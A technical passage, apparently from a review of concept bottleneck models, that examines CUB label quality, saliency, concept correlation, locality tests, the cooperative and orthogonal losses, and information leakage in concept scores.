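Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the original marks for each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs, or about 84% when counting only the marks that annotators were most certain of. The CBMs they trained match the species-level labels about 95% of the time. They conclude that accuracy so far above 82% must come from cues to the species. Such cues probably explain much of the gap, but a predictor that uses the right evidence could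 also exceed 82%. Each mark was made by one non-expert, and a predictor that detects the beak reliably could match the majority label for the species more often than that person did.

### What saliency maps show

One common way to make a saliency map, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, such as random noise, and blends it gradually into the photograph $x$. For concept $j$, it gives pixel $i$ the value

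$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the concept's score on the photograph and its score on the baseline.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew saliency maps for joint and independent CBMs on CUB, using training photographs on which both models predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird in both models. The map for "leg colour" missed the leg, and two other saliency methods gave the same result. Joint training can't be the whole cause, because the independent model's concept predictor is trained without the species loss. The species-level labels, which both models share, are a likelier cause.

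The paper's evidence about pixels is a set of example images, with no count of how often the maps miss. Its error figures mostly concern leakage. A joint model with a single concept graded knee X-rays with an error of 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 when the grade was predicted from the concept's true value. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) added more examples from CUB. In one, a photograph of a sparrow, the maps for "brown upperparts", "striped breast" and "bill shorter than head" were similar.

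Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, found that some methods produce much the same map after the network's weights are randomised. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might not suit concept bottlenecks. Even a correct map shows only which part of the image the predictor used. If a "black beak" score depended on the beak's length rather than its colour, the map would still highlight the beak.

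Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, made better use of the maps by varying the data while keeping the type of model fixed. Each image shows three playing cards, the concepts are the individual cards, and the label is the rank of the hand. Two versions of the dataset had many combinations of cards. In the third, each label had one fixed hand, and the six hands used only 11 different cards. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% on all three versions.

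Furby and colleagues then measured how much of the positive saliency for a card's concept fell on that card rather than the other two. With varied hands, the share was mostly 70% to 80%, compared with 30% to 40%, about chance level, for an ordinary network trained without concept labels. With fixed hands, most concepts had a low share. For example, the 2 and 4 of hearts only appeared together, so the labels could not distinguish them. The 4 of clubs and the 4 of spades each appeared in two hands with different cards, and the model located both correctly. Appearing with different cards did not guarantee success, however, since the 3 of hearts and the 4 of diamonds also appeared in two hands each, and neither is among the successes the paper lists.

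Their results on real chest X-rays were less clear. They compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists, and even the best-located finding had, on average, just under 40% of its positive saliency inside the outline. When they gave every X-ray in a class the same concept labels, the model used similar regions for all the findings. This model still beat the one with per-image labels on some findings, including lung opacity, which can happen because a region used for every finding will be the correct one for some of them.

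### Breaking the correlation on purpose

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, ran the experiment from the wings and beaks table using solid shapes instead of birds. They generated 10,000 images per dataset, with two to four shapes in each image, and used the presence of each of six shapes as the concepts. In each training set, two of the shapes always appeared together or not at all, but the test images had no such correlation.

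| Shapes that always co-occur | Accuracy, first shape | Accuracy, second shape | Worst accuracy among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 82.3% (sphere) |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% (cylinder) |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 97.6% (cylinder) |

Often the network learned the more distinctive shape, such as the torus, and used it to predict the other. With the cube and the sphere, it partly learned both. The last column shows that accuracy fell for concepts that weren't correlated with anything. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cylinders and cubes share visual features, which the network didn't learn when it could use the torus to predict the cube. In that case, training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy for the cylinder by 21 points, which supports this explanation.

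A perfect correlation is an extreme case. Accuracy for the icosphere dropped only when its correlation with the torus was about 0.9 or more, though this threshold was lower with less training data. An ordinary test set with the same correlations as the training data didn't reveal the fault.

For real photographs, they compared a concept's accuracy on two sets of test images: those where it and a second concept are both present or both absent, and those where only one is present. On CUB, accuracy on the second set fell as the correlation between the concepts rose. This test needs no masks or image editing, but strongly correlated pairs leave few images to test on. With German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough. On CUB, the test also can't rule out that a predictor identifies the species and outputs its standard list of concepts, because the labels are set per species and such a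 predictor would be right on both sets.

Their remedy gives a larger weight in the concept loss to images in which only one of two correlated shapes appears. At a correlation of 0.94, a weight of 14 raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%, and a weight of 18 raised accuracy for the cube from 75.6% to 83.2%. In a balanced dataset with that correlation, about three images in 100 contain only one of the shapes, so a weight of 14 makes them count as 42. At a correlation of 1, there would be no such images to weight. Heidemann and colleagues tested the method with one correlated pair at a time, while CUB has many overlapping correlated pairs.

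### Hiding and changing parts of the image

Raman and colleagues altered the test images but not the training data. They call the smallest set of pixels that determines a concept its local region. A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't change the concept's score.

Their harshest test searches for whichever change outside the region moves the score the most. They ran it on artificial images in which each position holds a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so there were no correlations between positions for the networks to learn. The networks had perfect concept accuracy, but the search could still move their scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 for seven-layer networks. Because the search could alter the outside pixels without limit, the test shows that irrelevant pixels can change a score but doesn't show that they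 do so in ordinary images.

Masking is closer to ordinary use. The researchers blacked out either the concept's region or that of an unrelated concept and recorded the average change in the score. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Model and data | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
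| CEM, artificial shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CBM, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CEM, COCO | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CEM, CUB | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The averages include absent concepts, and hiding a tail shouldn't change a "red tail" score that is already low, so a small number in the middle column is weak evidence by itself. Comparing the columns is more informative. On the artificial shapes, the CBM mostly uses the right region. On CUB, hiding the right part of the bird has nearly the same effect as hiding the wrong part.

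Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs, partly because the adversarial search changed CEM scores less (0.72 against 1.0 for a CBM). Their masking results are evidence against this recommendation, because on the artificial shapes a CEM's score changes almost as much when they mask the unrelated shape as when they mask the relevant one. Their advice to train on varied combinations of concepts is better supported. On all three datasets, adding combinations narrowed the largest gap in score between images with the same true value of a concept.

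Using correlated evidence is sometimes reasonable. Suppose nine in ten white-chested birds have white tails. If a branch hides the tail of a white-chested bird, 0.9 is the right score for "white tail", as long as the proportion holds in the new data. Raman and colleagues object that the score reflects the body and not the tail, but they accept that a prediction about a hidden tail has to use something like chest colour.

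This limits what masking can establish. One predictor might use the tail when it is visible and the chest otherwise, while another never uses the tail, and both would keep a high "white tail" score when someone blacks out the tail. Recolouring the tail would separate them, because only the first predictor's score would change. The images Bader and colleagues made, such as the jay with a yellow crown, are therefore a more informative test than a black patch, and the CBM they tested failed it.

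Saralajew and colleagues repeated the occlusion test on CUB, using only concepts that were present and blurring the relevant part. A CEM's concept score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the part affected the CEM's predictions in ways the concept scores barely showed.

### Tying concepts to places

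One way to prevent a "wing" score from using the head is to limit how much of the image each score can depend on. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that compares every 33 × 33 pixel patch with a learned vector for the concept and takes the best match as the score. Its concept accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 95.8% for a similar model whose features covered the whole image. A linear classifier could identify 43% of species from its scores, down from 72% with the other model. Much of the species information in ordinary concept scores therefore seems to come from outside any single patch, although changing the network may also have had other effects.

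Small patches didn't ensure that the model used the right part of the bird. The researchers measured how often the best-matching patch lay within 15% of the bird's bounding-box diagonal from the named part. With species-level labels, this was true for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts. The head identifies the species well, so the model used it for bodies, wings and tails too. Training on per-image labels changed the figures to 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but tails reached only 8% and legs 4%.

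Other remedies add losses that reward the model for using the right location. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses a language model to write concepts that each combine a part with an attribute, then trains the bottleneck model to base each prediction on the relevant region. According to Saralajew and colleagues, that paper also found that earlier models trained without human concept labels kept 87% to 90% of a concept's score after the concept's region was deleted.

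Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, used people's marks of where the parts are. The model divides each CUB photograph into a 32 × 32 grid and has 12 attention units, one for each body part. A fixed table assigns "white throat" to the throat unit, "black wing" to the wing unit, and so on for 293 attributes, while a separate unit handles the 19 attributes for overall size and shape. If unit $p$ puts weight $A_{p,n}$ on grid cell $n$ at position $\Phi_n$, its centre of attention is

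$$m_p = \sum_n A_{p,n}\,\Phi_n.$$

In photographs where the part is visible and someone has marked its position, an auxiliary loss penalises the distance between $m_p$ and that position.

Without this loss, the units spread over the bird instead of concentrating on the parts they were named after. Marking well under 1% of the training photographs raised pointing accuracy from near chance to about three-quarters of the level reached by marking every photograph. The smallest set had about 27 photographs. Species accuracy stayed within a point of the fully supervised model's throughout, so it gave almost no indication of whether the units were in the right place.

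A part unit can attend to the right place and still use evidence from elsewhere in the image. The grid features come from a vision transformer (DINOv3), whose layers mix information from across the image before the part units receive it, so the feature for a wing cell can carry information about the head. Saralajew and colleagues point out that, in general, deep features need not correspond to the image region at their grid position. Ramachandram's fixed table ensures that the wing attributes use only the wing unit, but that unit may still contain information about more than the wing. Changing the bird's head while leaving its wing alone would test directly whether it does.

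## The cooperative label loss and the concept orthogonal loss

In 2023, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou proposed two losses that need only the species and concept labels that a bottleneck model already uses. Unlike losses that tie a concept to a place, they don't need someone to mark where parts such as throats and wings are. The cooperative label loss is designed to raise task accuracy, and the concept orthogonal loss is designed to make the concepts more accurate and less entangled. Both act on the features from which the model computes its concept scores.

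### A second label head

Inside the concept predictor $g$, an image network turns the photograph $x$ into a feature vector $q$, and a linear layer turns $q$ into concept scores. The cooperative model adds a second linear layer, $h$, which predicts the species directly from $q$. Since $g$ and $h$ share everything except their last layers, training $h$ to recognise jays also changes the features used to compute the "blue crown" score. The model's final prediction still comes from the label predictor $f$, which receives only the concept scores, so interventions work as usual.

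With both new losses, training minimises

$$\alpha \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x);\, c_j\big) + \beta\, L_Y\big(h(x);\, y\big) + L_Y\big(f(g(x));\, y\big) + \gamma\, L_{\text{COL}}(q).$$

Here $\alpha$ weights the concept losses, $\beta$ the loss of the extra head, and $\gamma$ the orthogonal loss, which compares the feature vectors of the photographs in a training batch. The loss for the final label has weight 1. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.01 in all their experiments, and their main bird result also uses $\gamma = 0.01$. The final label therefore dominates, as it did in Koh and colleagues' joint bird model. (The paper prints the final label term once with the predicted concepts as input and once with the symbol for the true ones, but its text describes the label predictor as receiving predictions.)

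Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou expect the extra head to supply "relevant knowledge about the task that could be absent in the bottleneck concepts". Since $f$ receives only the concept scores, this knowledge can improve the final answer only by making the concept predictions better or by entering the scores as extra information about the label, which is leakage.

A small example shows how the leak could happen. Suppose $q$ has two entries, one for the crown and one that $h$ uses to tell species apart, and equals $(2, 1)$ for blue jays and $(2, -1)$ for indigo buntings. If the concept layer gives these entries the weights 1 and 0.2, the "blue crown" logit is 2.2 for jays and 1.8 for buntings. Both logits mean "present", but the difference between them reveals the species. With weights of 1 and 0, both logits would be 2 and the leak would disappear. Training $h$ makes the second entry available, and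 the final label loss encourages the concept layer to give it some weight.

Koh and colleagues had already trained a network to learn concepts and species side by side. This multitask network, which they used as a control, had the lowest species error on CUB (0.162) but didn't respond to interventions. The cooperative model is roughly that network with a bottleneck label predictor attached to its concept outputs, so interventions on the concepts can change the predicted species.

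### From one class per image to many concepts

The orthogonal loss also has a forerunner. Ranasinghe, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Projection Loss*, worked with ordinary classifiers. The usual classification loss trains an image's features to match its own class better than the other classes, but doesn't fix how far apart the classes should be. Ranasinghe and colleagues added a term based on the cosine between two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Let $s$ be the average cosine between images of the same class in a batch, and $d$ the average between images of different classes. The added loss is

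$$(1 - s) + \lambda |d|.$$

The loss reaches zero when all images of a class share one direction and that direction is at right angles to every other class's. Ranasinghe and colleagues chose right angles over opposite directions because the classes are unrelated rather than opposed, and because the target stays the same whichever classes are in the batch. The gains were small but fairly consistent. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 76.2% to 77.0% on the larger ImageNet. On PACS, which tests a network on a visual style it has not trained on, such as sketches, average accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%.

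Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou replaced the class with the concepts. Two photographs now count as "same" for each concept on which their labels agree, and as "different" for each concept on which they disagree:

$$d_1 = \frac{1}{N_{=}} \sum_{c_j^{(i)} = c_j^{(m)}} \cos(q_i, q_m), \qquad d_2 = \frac{1}{N_{\neq}} \sum_{c_j^{(i)} \neq c_j^{(m)}} \cos(q_i, q_m),$$

$$L_{\text{COL}} = (1 - d_1) + \lambda |d_2|.$$

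The sums run over every pair of photographs $i$ and $m$ in the batch and every concept $j$, and $N_{=}$ and $N_{\neq}$ are the numbers of terms in their respective sums.

The paper prints sums, without dividing by the counts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou seem to have meant averages, because they describe pushing $d_1$ towards 1, and a sum over thousands of pairs could be far above 1 from the start. Ranasinghe and colleagues also print sums in their equations, but their pseudocode takes averages and leaves out the pairing of an image with itself. It also takes the absolute value of each cosine before averaging, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou built their code partly on Ranasinghe and colleagues' code, so theirs may well do the same. The analysis below uses the printed formula with averages in place of sums, and it applies to the code only if the code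 computes the same quantity.

### A batch of three photographs

This example uses three photographs and four concepts. Photograph A has the concept values 1100, B has 1000 and C has 0011. The cosines in the table are invented.

| Pair | Cosine | Concepts that agree | Concepts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |

The two averages are

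$$d_1 = \frac{3(0.9) + 1(0.4)}{4} = 0.775, \qquad d_2 = \frac{1(0.9) + 4(0.2) + 3(0.4)}{8} = 0.3625.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $0.225 + 0.3625 = 0.5875$.

The cosine between photographs A and B is 0.9, and this single value enters $d_1$ three times and $d_2$ once. Raising it therefore reduces the loss for three concepts and increases it for the fourth. No features can meet both targets for a pair that agrees on some concepts and disagrees on others. This conflict can't arise in Ranasinghe and colleagues' version, because each image has one class, so each pair is either "same" or "different".

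$L_{\text{COL}}$ compares photographs using one vector for each, and it pulls these vectors together or pushes them apart depending on how many concepts the photographs share. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou describe the loss as giving different concepts orthogonal directions, but the formula doesn't do that. To do so, it would have to compare vectors that each represent a concept, such as the weights that turn $q$ into that concept's score.

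The setting of $\lambda$ then matters a great deal. Collecting the terms for B and C, their cosine enters the loss with the coefficient

$$-\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{8}\lambda.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the coefficient is +0.125, so the loss falls as the two photographs move apart. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the value Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou chose, it is −0.231, so the loss falls as they move closer together. Yet B and C agree on only one of the four concepts, a property both birds lack. Using sums instead of averages changes the size of the coefficients but not their signs.

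At the published setting of $\lambda = 0.05$, the batch as a whole also has its lowest concept orthogonal loss when all three photographs point in exactly the same direction. In that case $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1, and the loss is 0.05. If A and B point the same way and C is at right angles to both, which looks much closer to the loss's purpose, the loss is 0.256. The order reverses at $\lambda = 1$, where the first arrangement has a loss of 1 and the second 0.375.

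For a larger batch, let $p$ be the average share of concepts on which two photographs agree, and $s$ the share for one particular pair. As long as $d_2$ is positive, the loss pulls that pair together when

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \lambda\, \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the loss pulls a pair together if the two agree on more concepts than average. Suppose each bird has a random tenth of the 312 properties. Two birds then agree on 82% of concepts on average, mostly because they lack the same properties, and even two birds with no property in common agree on about 80%. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the threshold is about 19%, so the loss pulls every pair together. At $\lambda = 10$ the threshold is about 98%, so the loss pushes nearly all pairs apart.

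The features don't necessarily all collapse to one direction, because the concept and label losses require the photographs to remain distinguishable, and the pull is strongest between the photographs that share the most. But "orthogonal" is a poor description of the term's effect at a weight of 0.05. The smallest weight Ranasinghe and colleagues tried on their separation term was 0.5.

Two of the paper's own experiments fit this reading. In one, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou varied $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 10, and task accuracy on CUB stayed between 83.6% and 84.1%. They take this to show that the loss is robust. It also suggests that separating the photographs isn't what helps with the species, because on the calculation above this range runs from almost no separation to a great deal. (Since the whole orthogonal loss has a weight of only 0.01, its effect on task accuracy may be small at any $\lambda$.)

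In the other experiment, they added copies of 10% to 100% of the concepts to the concept list, as a worst case of concepts too similar to be orthogonal. Task accuracy was 83.2% to 83.9%, compared with 84.1% without copies. With the averaged formula, copying every concept doubles both the sums and the counts, which leaves $d_1$ and $d_2$ unchanged. The 100% condition therefore doesn't make the loss harder to satisfy. It would have if the loss had given each concept its own direction, because a concept and its copy would then conflict.

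Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou kept all 312 CUB attributes instead of Koh and colleagues' 112, but say that they binarised them in the same way. If that includes the majority vote within each species, two photographs of the same species have the same concept labels, and the loss pulls them together more strongly than any other pair. It then works largely as a species-clustering loss, similar to the one it was developed from. Clustering by species could raise concept accuracy without making the model any better at detecting crowns or beaks.

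Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou accept part of this. They write that $d_1$ and $d_2$ oppose each other when two photographs share some of their concepts, and they suggest that the network responds by learning many features that are mostly inactive, each representing some combination of concepts. The concept layer then adds up the relevant ones. As evidence, they report that activations with the loss have a large peak at 0 and a much smaller one at 1. That fits their explanation, but features that each respond to a single species would probably produce a similar distribution.

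### Results on ordinary test photographs

The table gives percentages for CUB, with test photographs from the same source as the training data. The last column gives the results for each model with the orthogonal loss added.

| Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept accuracy with orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.3 | – | – |
| Independent CBM | 76.0 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
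| Sequential CBM | 76.3 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Joint CBM | 80.1 | 93.2 | 96.4 |
| CEM | 82.5 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| Cooperative model | 83.6 | 93.9 | 97.3 |

Adding the orthogonal loss to the cooperative model raises its task accuracy to 84.1%. The pattern is the same on the other datasets. The margins are smaller on AwA2, where the standard network reaches 96.2%, the cooperative model 96.6% and the model with both losses 97.0%. They are larger on the cancer scans, where the figures are 51.1%, 53.4% and 54.2%, though the gap between the last two is within the error bars.

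Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou conclude that a concept model can be more accurate than a network without a bottleneck, so interpretability needn't reduce accuracy. But they trained the standard network without concept labels, while the cooperative model had 312 of them for every photograph. A fairer comparison would be with a multitask network like Koh and colleagues', trained on the same labels as the cooperative model but without a bottleneck. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the multitask network beat the standard one by 1.3 percentage points, the same margin by which the cooperative model beats the standard network here. The two studies used different concept lists, so the match is partly luck, but it is what one would expect if the gain came from the extra labels and the bottleneck contributed nothing.

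The extra head alone does little for concept accuracy, which is 93.9% in the cooperative model and 96.6% in an independent CBM. Adding the orthogonal loss raises the cooperative model to 97.3% and cuts the average number of wrong values per photograph from about 19 to about 8. But an independent CBM with the same loss reaches 97.2%, and the difference is within the error bars. The orthogonal loss adds 3.2 points to the joint model and 3.4 to the cooperative one, but only 0.6 to the independent and sequential models, whose concept predictors never train on species labels. It therefore mostly restores accuracy that the label losses had reduced.

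It may be possible to recover that accuracy without constraining angles. The joint and cooperative models give their concept labels a weight of only 0.01, and the orthogonal loss gives the same labels a second way to influence the features. The natural control would be to raise $\alpha$ in the cooperative model without the orthogonal loss, but Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou varied the weights only with that loss included. Across seven combinations of weights between 0.01 and 1, task accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 84.2% and concept accuracy from 96.8% to 97.5%, so the full method doesn't depend on careful tuning.

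The size of the problem also varies between studies. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou justify the orthogonal loss partly by saying that Koh and colleagues found lower concept accuracy in joint models. Koh and colleagues did find that on the knee X-rays, but on the birds their joint model had the lowest concept error of the three CBMs. The original bird experiments therefore did not show the three-point deficit that the orthogonal loss repairs in the table above.

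Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used the oracle impurity score to test whether the concepts had become less entangled. The score compares how well one concept's representation predicts the other concepts with how well its true value predicts them, and lower is better. It was 0.19 for a joint CBM and 0.14 for the cooperative model with both losses. The two models differ in both the extra head and the orthogonal loss, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped. The impurity score corresponds to interconcept leakage and doesn't measure anything about the label, whereas *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which compares concept models on synthetic benchmarks, also reports concepts-task leakage.

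The CEM figures are the least trustworthy of the baselines. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used a concept weight of 0.01 for every model, whereas the original CEM paper used 5, and they acknowledge that this might have skewed their results. With the original weight, CEM could well have had better concept accuracy than the 94.8% in the table, but the effect on its task accuracy is harder to guess.

A later retest found much less benefit from the extra head. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) compared the cooperative model with standard CBMs on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA. The researchers tuned the extra head's weight more thoroughly than anything else in their study because they kept seeing so little difference. The best values were 5 on CUB, 10 on AwA2 and 0.01 on CelebA. They still found "negligible differences" in accuracy and in the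 response to interventions, except that interventions worked better on AwA2, and they dropped the cooperative model from their remaining experiments. The retest doesn't cover the orthogonal loss, and its set-up differs from the original in several ways. But if the original gain of 3.5 points over a joint CBM were a general property of the method, it should have been visible in the retest, so the gain probably depends on details of the original experiments.

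### Does label information travel with the scores?

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested for leakage by rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1. With both losses, rounding at test time lowered task accuracy on CUB from 84.1% to 84.0%, and training with rounded scores lowered it to 83.2%. Without the orthogonal loss, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 83.0% with rounding at test time and to 82.1% with rounding in training. On the cancer scans, rounding at test time also lowered the full method's accuracy by 0.1 points. They conclude that the model can learn good concepts "without necessarily leaking information".

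The test shows that the full model hardly uses the decimals of its scores when it has the full concept list. But the test is weak, because 312 yes/no values probably identify most of the species by themselves, so a label predictor needs little else. Rounding also would not remove a leak through the concept predictor's mistakes.

Results with fewer concepts are more informative. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou trained every model on random subsets of the CUB concepts to show that the cooperative model still works well when concept labels are scarce. The table gives task accuracy in percent.

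| Model | 10% of concepts | 25% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 33.6 | 62.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Sequential CBM | 45.5 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Joint CBM | 75.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| CEM | 76.1 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Cooperative model | 81.4 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Cooperative model with orthogonal loss | 82.4 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 84.1 |

Removing nine out of ten concepts lowers the independent CBM's accuracy by 42 points and the cooperative model's by 2. With about 31 concepts, the cooperative model with both losses matches the 82.3% accuracy of a standard network that uses the whole photograph. If the cooperative model's predictions depended on the concept values, removing most of the concepts should have lowered its accuracy more.

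With 10% of the concepts and no orthogonal loss, the cooperative model names the species correctly far more often than the independent and sequential models, but its concept accuracy is lower (92.5% against 94.2%). Better concept predictions therefore can't explain its lead. The most natural explanation is that its concept scores carry information about the species beyond the concept values. Most of the lead comes with joint training, since the joint CBM already reaches 75.2% species accuracy, and the extra head adds another six points.

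The independent model is a sensible comparison because its label predictor never trains on the scores, and Espinosa Zarlenga also uses it as a minimal-leakage baseline. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which trains label predictors on nested concept lists of increasing length, offers a parallel. An ordinary joint CBM with 16 concepts reached 65.8% on CUB, compared with 63.2% for the nested model's 16-concept predictor. The researchers expected this gap because a joint model trained on 16 concepts alone has more freedom to distort them to suit the task.

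The argument is somewhat tighter for the animal dataset, AwA2, where a tenth of the 85 concepts is eight or nine. The independent CBM predicts these with 94.7% accuracy, an average of less than half an error per photograph, so it must get all of them right in at least half of the photographs. But it identifies the animal correctly in only 42.4% of photographs, so it often misidentifies the animal even when it predicts all these concepts correctly. The cooperative model uses the same number of concepts and predicts them less accurately, but identifies the animal correctly in 92.6% of photographs.

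This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, mainly because nobody has measured how well the true values of the concepts on the short lists would predict the species. Leakage, as *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it and as Makonnen and colleagues later set out to estimate it, can't exceed the uncertainty about the species that remains once the true concept values are known. If 31 true values identified every bird species, that uncertainty would be zero and so would the leakage, however well the cooperative model performed. Its lead would then mean that it makes concept errors that do less harm to its label predictions.

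That possibility is more plausible given that thirty-one yes/no values have over two billion combinations and CUB has only 200 species. The independent CBM's 33.6% is also not an upper limit on the accuracy these values can support, because it partly reflects other problems. Its label predictor was trained on clean values but receives uncertain scores at test time, and this mismatch could account for part of the 12-point gap to the sequential model. A different label predictor might also have used the same values better.

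The choice of concepts matters as well. Espinosa Zarlenga's independent CBM reached 47.6% with only 22 concepts, 14 points more than Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's did with about 31. Those 22 came from the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept because each is present in at least ten species. A random tenth of all 312 attributes would contain only about 11 of the 112 on average, and the other 20 would be absent from nearly every bird. This helps explain why Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's independent model did so badly, but it makes it harder to see how their cooperative model could reach 81.4% from the concept values alone.

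Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou list their reliance on accuracy as a test of leakage among the paper's limitations. Two small experiments would largely settle whether the model leaks. One is to repeat the rounding test on the model with 31 concepts, where the decimals could add the most information. The other is to train a flexible classifier on the true values of the same 31 concepts, to estimate the highest accuracy those concepts allow. If that estimate were near 50%, a cooperative model with 81% accuracy would have to be using information beyond those values.

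## Other training losses that constrain what concepts encode

Almudévar and colleagues add a loss term that penalises a "blue crown" score for also revealing the species, which neither the cooperative loss nor the orthogonal loss does.

### Penalising surplus information

Their minimal CBM targets $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, the information that the score $z_j$ carries about the photograph once the concept's true value is known. For one photograph, training minimises

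$$-\log q(y \mid z) \;-\; \beta \sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) \;+\; \gamma \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big).$$

The first term is the label loss and the second is the concept loss with weight $\beta$. The third term, which is new, compares the scores the network produces from the photograph, $p(z_j \mid x)$, with the scores expected from the concept's value alone, $q(z_j \mid c_j)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. If they match on every photograph, the score depends only on the concept.

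The network computes a score $f_j(x)$ and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The target distribution has the same spread and is centred on $m_j$, which is 3 for a concept that is present and −3 for one that is absent. The divergence is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(f_j(x) - m_j)^2$. If jays score 4 for "blue crown" and buntings score 2, the penalty is 0.5 for each bird, and it is zero for both only if both score 3.

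The noise stops the network from using a tiny gap instead. With a gap of 0.2, the best guess at the species from one score is right only 54% of the time. A gap of 0.2 in each of 112 concepts would raise that to about 85%, because the noise averages out, but the penalties add up to 0.56 per photograph. A single gap of about 2.1 gives the same accuracy for the same total penalty, so spreading a leak across many concepts doesn't reduce the penalty.

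The table shows the effect of raising $\gamma$. As before, leakage is the share of uncertainty about withheld properties that the scores remove. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D task accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 task accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Minimal CBM, low $\gamma$ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 18.0 | 72.4 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
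| Minimal CBM, medium $\gamma$ | 6.7 | 46.0 | 18.1 | 70.8 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, high $\gamma$ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The loss works as intended on MPI3D, where leakage disappears at the highest setting and task accuracy falls to roughly what binary concept values allow. It barely works on CIFAR-10, which Almudévar and colleagues attribute to the network's limits on varied images. Concept accuracy there is only about 85%. When the network is uncertain whether a concept is present, the score with the lowest expected penalty lies somewhere between −3 and 3, and its exact value still reveals something about the image.

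The Shapes3D results show a weakness in the leakage measure. The withheld properties in that test are the floor and wall colours, so the measure can miss scores that still reveal the object's shape, which is the label. At low $\gamma$, measured leakage falls from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still identifies the shape every time, while the listed concepts support only about 30% accuracy.

Interventions also work better on ordinary test data. When a person marks a concept as present, the obvious value to enter is 3, so nobody has to choose a percentile of the training logits. At low and medium $\gamma$, minimal CBMs gained the most from corrections on CIFAR-10 and CUB. The models hardly differed on AwA2, where little information leaks anyway. Choosing $\gamma$ is hard because nobody has labels for the withheld properties outside an experiment. Almudévar and colleagues suggest tuning it with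 the oracle impurity score, whose rank correlation with measured leakage was between 0.66 and 0.90.

The loss compares each concept's score with its label, regardless of which part of the photograph produced the score. On CUB, a predictor that recognises a jay by its silhouette and outputs exactly 3 for every concept on the jay's list incurs no penalty. The loss therefore addresses extra information in the scores but does not prevent the predictor from using the wrong evidence.

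Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise a different quantity. With $z$ for the network's features and $\hat{c}$ for the concept scores, they maximise

$$I(z; \hat{c}) + I(\hat{c}; y) - \beta\, I(x; \hat{c}).$$

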